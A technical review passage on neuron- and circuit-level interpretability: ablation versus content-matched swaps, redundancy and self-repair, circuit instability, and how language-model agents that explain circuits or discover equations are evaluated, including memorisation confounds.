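In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two lettered options. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right letter minus its score for the wrong one, and selected 12 neurons mainly by how much zeroing them lowered the margin.

By the usual standards, the group looked like a good explanation. Zeroing it cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' individual effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same group on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%.

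Instead of zeroing the neurons, Yavuz then gave them their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter. A typical neuron's value had a size of about 2.5 and differed by only about 0.12 from that neuron's average on the other questions, so zeroing changed it about 20 times as much as a swap did. The model's answers depended on a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that this signal carried information about Paris or Stockholm.

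This kind of swap is a content-matched control, which keeps a neuron's value in its normal range for the task and changes only what differs between the two inputs. Random neurons can't provide this check, because most don't supply a signal the model relies on. The selection method also favoured neurons with large constant values, since zeroing changes those values the most.

All the questions were about capitals, so the control does not rule out that the group carries information they had in common, such as the topic or the answer format.

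### Changing Scar to Simba with fewer neurons

The second experiment used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, called the bridge, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each model, kept the ones it could answer.

For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their values from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The margin was now the score for the final answer minus the score for the bridge. A patch flipped the answer if it made the bridge score higher than the final answer.

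| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains that flipped with the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains that flipped with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped chains with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset of neurons that could flip the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma, so the full group was unnecessary. In many chains, two subsets of the group with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

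These groups depended on the question. When Yavuz patched the same neurons on a different chain, using values from that chain's own first step, the margin typically fell by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the original chain. But patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin on the original chain by 85% to 92%. About half of the effect therefore came from disrupting the answer in general and did not require the matching bridge.

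The samples are small, and many of the same chains appear in all three models. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores, without checking what text the model would generate. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so a chain with no separate subsets among them might still have some elsewhere in the network. The subset sizes also do not carry over to a model as large as Goodfire's. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

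### Why confident answers have fewer alternatives

Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Across the three models, 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4 had them, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, because the cutoff of 4 came from inspecting the Qwen results and the chains differed in more than their margins.

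Additive effects would produce the same pattern. Suppose patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.7, and the effects add up. If the margin is 3, any five neurons flip the answer, so the first five and the last five are separate subsets that each flip it. If the margin is 6, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. The neurons are the same in both cases, and none is a spare copy of another. Different subsets look like different mechanisms because the criterion is only whether the answer flips.

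This explanation can be tested. If the effects add up and no neuron works against the others, two separate subsets can both flip the answer only when the full group's effect is more than twice the margin. In Gemma, the median effect was 1.80 times the margin on the seven chains that were usable in all three models. Yet five of the seven had separate flipping subsets, so the effect was at most 1.80 times the margin in at least two of those five. In those chains, either the subsets partly duplicated each other's effect or other neurons in the group worked against them. Yavuz found some duplication on average, since a subset's combined effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

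### Self-repair

Networks can also compensate for an ablation. Removing a component changes the inputs to later components, some of which then contribute more. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes two examples of this self-repair. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that did little until the researchers ablated the heads that normally supply a name. McGrath and colleagues described a similar response to the loss of an important head or layer, which they called the Hydra effect.

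Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup head adds nothing. When the first head is ablated, the backup adds 2, so the score falls by only 1. The ablation therefore understates the first head's normal contribution by two thirds. Holding the backup at its normal value during the ablation would lower the score by the full 3. Ablating both heads would also lower it by 3, although ablating the backup alone would not change it.

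A harmless ablation doesn't show that a component is idle. Several routes may contribute to the answer all the time, so redundancy can exist even if no other component compensates for the ablation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the model had spread the fact over several interpretable paths.

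### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

Exhaustive counts in toy networks had already found many circuits for one task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits in pretrained models. Their main task was indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 must supply the right name, as in the earlier example about Juana and Kristi. They trained a search to find a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections.

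The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both scored the right name higher every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. The paper describes this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies above 91%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation, unlike backups that become active only after an ablation. But when they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit worked independently of the first, the network should have kept performing the task. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of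 the network is inactive. The search also favoured this outcome because it rewarded circuits whose removal broke the task.

The shared connections seem to matter. The circuits from 20 searches had only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone were more than 90% accurate, and three of them reached 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Testing one connection at a time would have missed this combined effect. Its cause is less clear because the three connections form a single chain from the input to the output. Cutting one already breaks the chain, so the further damage from cutting a second must come through other routes that use the same connections.

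### Circuits that change with the data and the method

An arbitrary choice in the search method can also change the circuit it finds. ACDC, a widely used method, tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order in which ACDC considered the heads within each layer, the circuits changed substantially.

The circuits varied more when ACDC ablated discarded connections by setting them to zero than when it used their values from another prompt. With values from another prompt, the circuits averaged 353 connections and had 174 in common, or 29% of the 608 that appeared in at least one circuit. With zeros, they averaged 2,195 connections and had 302 in common, or 4% of 6,951.

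A stricter goal made the circuits more alike. Using another method, Chen and colleagues first scored circuits only on choosing the right name, and the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they scored circuits on matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the minimum overlap rose to 34%. Much of the original variety therefore came from a goal that ignored most of the model's output, but more than one circuit still met the stricter goal.

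Resampling the prompts can change a circuit too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measure a connection's importance by patching it on each input and averaging the changes in the output. In GPT-2, these changes varied widely between inputs even when they calculated them exactly. A circuit search then keeps or drops each connection based on its average. If the cutoff is 0.10, a connection whose average moves from 0.101 in one sample of prompts to 0.099 in the next drops out, although its importance has hardly changed. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were unstable under nearly every variation they tried, including resampled data, paraphrased prompts and different ways of estimating the effects.

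Some of this instability comes from estimation error rather than from the network itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a new method for estimating importance produced circuits at least as stable under resampling as those from a standard method, with similar faithfulness. In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) obtained highly stable circuits by leaving borderline components undecided.

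However, a circuit that turns up in every example of a task may not be specific to that task. Like the 12 neurons in the capital-city experiment, it may be something the model needs for almost any question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, were similar across examples of a task, but ablating one task's circuit harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples.

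### Telling redundancy from a weak test

When two groups of neurons both pass a test, the network may contain two parts that can do the same job, or the test may accept groups that don't do the job. A content-matched swap distinguishes these cases. For the *Lion King* question, researchers could replace each group's values with those from a riddle with the same wording about another film. The answer should move towards the other film's character if the group carries the character's identity, and stay the same if the group only supplies a constant signal.

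If researchers swap only one group and nothing changes, the result is ambiguous because the other group may still supply the original information. They therefore need to change each group separately and then both together.

| | Zeroing one group | Zeroing both | Swapping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group can do the job alone | little damage | much more damage than the two separate effects combined | answer follows the new input |
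| Each group contributes a share | some damage | about the sum of the two effects | answer moves towards the new input |
| Both groups supply a constant signal | some damage | depends on how the signals combine | no change |

In the capital-city experiment, another part of the network could have compensated for the swap and hidden its effect. This is unlikely because the swapped neurons' recorded values barely changed between questions, so those neurons can carry little information about which question the model is answering.

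Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their circuit tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference in all six. This makes their finding of interchangeable circuits in the Pythia models more convincing, although the tests could have missed accuracy differences smaller than one to three percentage points.

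They also found that many studies test circuits too leniently by keeping every outgoing connection of each component, including those the search discarded. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

According to Yavuz, Goodfire's public account doesn't specify how the researchers removed the 18 neurons, how they chose the size of the group or how smaller subsets behave. The group has 262,144 subsets, but testing a sample of them would show whether a handful of neurons is enough. Replacing the neurons' values with those from a riddle about another film would take far fewer runs and would test whether the group carries any information about *The Lion King*.

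## AI agents that propose and test explanations of circuits

Yavuz exposed the weakness of the capital-city neurons by choosing a test that earlier controls had left out. Researchers have started to let agents choose the tests. These agents are language models that run software tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Hayes and colleagues' system wrote programs for attention heads, but people had fixed its tests in advance. An agent can design its own experiments, so it could in principle look for rival explanations and try to rule them out. So far, researchers have mostly judged agents by whether they reach a known answer, which an agent can do without ruling out any rival explanations.

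### An agent that gives each head a role

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives a circuit that researchers have already located, along with 20 prompts for the circuit's task. It studies one component at a time and can look at attention patterns, patch in values from another prompt, or apply the "logit lens", which converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token. After each batch of results, it writes several hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. After an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls, it gives a short description of the component's role. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions.

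Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained:

| Task | Model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choosing a later year ("from the year 1732 to the year 17") | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 2 |
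| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming the colour of a listed object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

A second language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published roles for that circuit. The agent's answers were usually close to the experts' but rarely matched them perfectly. A system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well. The scores are therefore no evidence that choosing experiments helped the agent.

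The scoring was also lenient, because the judge always chose from a short list. In the task about years, all four MLP blocks have one published role and all eight heads have the other, so a description that reflected only the component's type could have earned full marks.

### When the published answer is doubtful

Some of the agent's apparent errors may be errors in the published work. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This doesn't refute the original label, which concerned a single task, but as a general description of the head, the label would be wrong in most cases.

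The box task has a larger discrepancy. The published analysis gives 40 heads the role of fetching the correct object, but only 12 of them attended most to that object in more than half of the 500 examples, and one did so in only 2%. An agent that accurately described one of the other 28 heads could lose marks for it.

### Recall and informed guessing

An agent can also match the experts because its model was trained on their paper. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for indirect object identification, without giving it any experimental results, it gave the published role for at least 16 of the 18 heads, though it also gave one of them a second, incorrect role. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

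The agent's work gave little sign that Claude had recognised the task. Claude did not mention it, most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers still contained mistakes.

For the box task, Claude wrote that it had no specific information about the circuit, but still outlined a process close to the published one: link each object to its box, store the link, find the box named in the question, and retrieve the object. Almost any system that solves the task must do something like this, so the outline fits many rival mechanisms and can match an expert's summary without containing any evidence about the network.

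To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the indirect-object task. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels and fell substantially only when α exceeded 0.7. The drop shows that Claude was using the results, since noise would not have affected answers drawn from memory alone. Accuracy may have held steady at lower noise levels because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because it could still interpret the noisy results correctly.

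The noise is fairly easy to see through. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the recipient's name, and α is 0.6. The name keeps at least 0.36, while the shuffled copy might add 0.54 to an irrelevant word, making that word look more important in a single prompt. But if the shuffling differs between prompts, the false peak lands on different words while the recipient's name stands out every time, so comparing ten prompts would reveal the pattern.

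Researchers could run a more decisive test by giving the agent genuine results from one head under another head's number. The agent would describe the head that produced the results if it relied on them, or the head whose number it saw if it relied on memory.

### Swapping heads that should be interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. They measured how much each swap changed the model's next-token probabilities, then averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

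They then scored each grouping of heads with a silhouette score. For one head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads in each circuit.

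| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones. In the Pythia circuit, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

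The test evaluates how an agent groups the heads, but not how it describes them. An agent that grouped the heads correctly but mixed up the descriptions of those that copy a name and those that suppress it would get the same score. The distance can also be misleadingly small or large. Two unnecessary heads will look interchangeable even if they do different things, because swapping them has little effect. And two heads with the same role may fail the test if they represent the same information in different ways, much as the networks trained on moving bodies could encode one force in many forms. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

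### Circuits whose programs are known

Memorised answers are less of a problem if the circuits are obscure and their true roles are known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 small transformers with 163 components. Each transformer began as a RASP program compiled with Tracr. Further training made its weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The benchmark leaves out indirect object identification because models might have memorised it.

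The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes one hypothesis and tests it by intervention. If the test supports the hypothesis, HyVE moves on to the next component. Otherwise it tries again, up to three times. At the end, it assigns each component one of five role tags, describes its role in writing, and infers the task of the whole network. Two language models scored the written answers, and the lower score counted.

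| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 76% | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 83% | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| Correct task without the testing stage | 69% | 65% | 60% | 24% |
| Code that ran without errors | 80% | 93% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2, 17 components) | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

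The tags seem to be an easy and less informative test, since an agent that always chose the most common tag would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

Most of the problems arose in designing and running tests, after the agents had proposed a hypothesis. The three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but its code failed about half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that nearly always ran but designed weaker tests.

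In a network that flags spam words, one component's true role was to detect spam words at each position. An agent proposed instead that the component combined information from earlier tokens to detect spam patterns. The planned test was to alter the component at spam positions and check for a drop in performance. Both explanations predict that drop, so the result could not have distinguished them.

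Removing the testing stage lowered whole-task scores by 1 to 14 percentage points, so testing helped, but most correct answers did not depend on a causal test. Khan and colleagues found the same when they gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, but ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

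Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Human raters judged 8 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 10 role descriptions correct, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had produced the best descriptions on the benchmark, but in this larger model it often treated signs of the answer in a component's output as proof that the component helped produce the answer.

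These results come from models of 2025 and early 2026, and neither study appears to have a published replication with later models. Newer models probably write code that fails less often. They may also have memorized more circuits, because their training data can include more of the interpretability literature.

### Recited laws in equation discovery

This problem appeared earlier in equation discovery. In a standard test, programs try to recover equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* textbooks. *LLM-SR* (2024), which introduced a method where language models write equations as programs, reported that the method's error on these problems fell to a low level within a few attempts, often on the first. A language model also predicted the textbook equations much better than newly invented ones. Both results suggest that the models were reproducing memorized equations rather than inferring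 them from data.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, designed a benchmark to prevent this. It has two parts:

- **LSR-Transform** has 111 problems that rearrange known equations. For example, the formula for relativistic mass, m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), could become a formula for speed, v = c√(1 − m₀²/m²).
- **LSR-Synth** has 128 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science that add invented terms to familiar ones. A reaction rate might contain the usual −kA² and also the unusual kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

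To check whether models were recalling equations from memory, Shojaee and colleagues asked them to write the equations from the problem descriptions alone. The best model found the right form for 7% of the rearranged equations and almost none of the invented ones. These low rates are encouraging, but they partly result from the design, because the researchers had already removed rearranged problems that a model could solve without data. With data, the best method found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations.

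Scores have since risen, mainly for prediction. *InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) used a language model to guide PySR and predicted every test point to within 10% on 80% of the LSR-Transform problems, up from 50% in the original study. *AutoSR* recovered an equivalent formula for all six problems selected from that set, which is weak evidence about the other 105.

On LSR-Synth, equations that predict well are often incorrect. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared methods on a version with 129 problems. A method passed the prediction test if more than 95% of its predictions were within 1% of the true value.

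| Method | Passed the prediction test | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library, no language model | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| SR-Scientist, an agent | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |

SR-Scientist (Xia et al., *SR-Scientist*, 2026) analyses data and tests equations by running code. A newer agent (Li, Hu and colleagues, *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, 2026) averaged 61.3% on the prediction test across three language models. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) reports that LLM-SR still found the correct form in only about 4% of cases with two recent Qwen models, or about 6% with an added step that diagnoses and repairs the equation.

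The top row of the table comes from a simple program that Yao and colleagues wrote. It builds equations from a fixed list of at most 60 terms, such as powers, sines and exponentials, without information about what the variables mean. In at least 58% of its runs, it found an equation that predicted well but did not have the accepted form. Some of these equations may just be rewritings of the accepted one, because the judging rule counted any disputed case as wrong, but the rest are rival explanations.

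The program's success also limits what the benchmark can show about language models. Adding a language model's suggestions to the fixed list left the prediction score almost unchanged, at 77.3%. The suggestions helped only when Yao and colleagues cut the list down to powers and products, in which case the score rose from 27.5% to 58.1%. An equation can therefore be new even if all its parts are in any standard library.

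The benchmark does not remove recall entirely either. *A-SR* (2026) points out that rearranged equations keep recognisable fragments and that the problem descriptions give hints. Yao and colleagues measured how much such hints help by hiding the variables' names and the scientific field. When the system used only the language model's suggestions, this reduced the share of problems that passed the prediction test from 49.8% to 41.1%.

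### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose explanations A and B predict the same result for every experiment an agent has run. Only A resembles explanations in published papers, so the agent picks it 95% of the time. Three separate runs will then all return A about 86% of the time (0.95³). Their agreement is no evidence for A over B, because it is equally likely whichever explanation is true.

Using models from different companies helps only if their assumptions differ. Claude and GPT-5 both recalled parts of the same circuit, presumably because they had learned from the same papers. An expert's agreement is similarly weak evidence when the agent has learned from that expert's work. Even without recall, an agent and an expert may both rely on familiar roles, such as previous-token heads and induction heads, and overlook a mechanism that has no name yet.

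An agent's agreement with a published explanation is informative when the agent would have given a different answer for a different network. Researchers can check this by hiding cues that could help the agent recall the answer, as Yao and colleagues did with variable names. For a circuit, they could conceal the model's name and the heads' numbers, and replace well-known prompts with unfamiliar ones. They could also alter the network so that the published explanation is no longer true and test whether the agent detects the change. These checks would show that an explanation depends on the evidence, but researchers would still have to search for alternatives to show that no other explanation fits.

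### Agents that search for rivals

Defenders of agents can reply that agents could be good at searching for rival explanations. An agent can write many hypotheses quickly and test each on new prompts, and it has no theory of its own to defend. Haklay and colleagues built part of this into their system by instructing it to propose two to five hypotheses after each set of results, along with experiments that would show which is most plausible.

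In one published run, the agent studied a head that copies the recipient's name in sentences such as "John gave a drink to". It considered whether the head responds only to giving, finds the other person whatever the verb, or prefers the name that came first. It then tried sentences about talking and listening, reversed the order of the names and added a third person. These tests are sensible because the hypotheses predict different results, and the one-shot system could not have run them. But the evaluation compared only the final description with the published role, so eliminating the alternatives earned no credit.

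HyVE is less suited to this work. It considers one hypothesis at a time and stops at the first that its test supports, so it misses any others that would pass the same test. It also intervenes on one component at a time, so it could overlook a pair of attention heads that can compensate for each other.

The Llama-3-8B circuit offers some evidence that agents can distinguish between rival explanations of the same observation. Several of its components seemed to contain the answer but had little effect when researchers intervened on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally told these apart from the components that mattered. However, the researchers had chosen the components, and the agent had to settle only one kind of question about each.

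Nobody appears to have shown that an agent can find the rival explanations of a circuit and reliably design tests that separate them. To measure this, researchers could compile two programs that produce the same outputs through different steps, as Lžičař did, and give the agent one of the resulting networks without saying which. A good agent would name both candidate programs and choose an intervention that would affect them differently. Some of the networks should contain duplicate parts, so that the correct answer is sometimes that two explanations remain.
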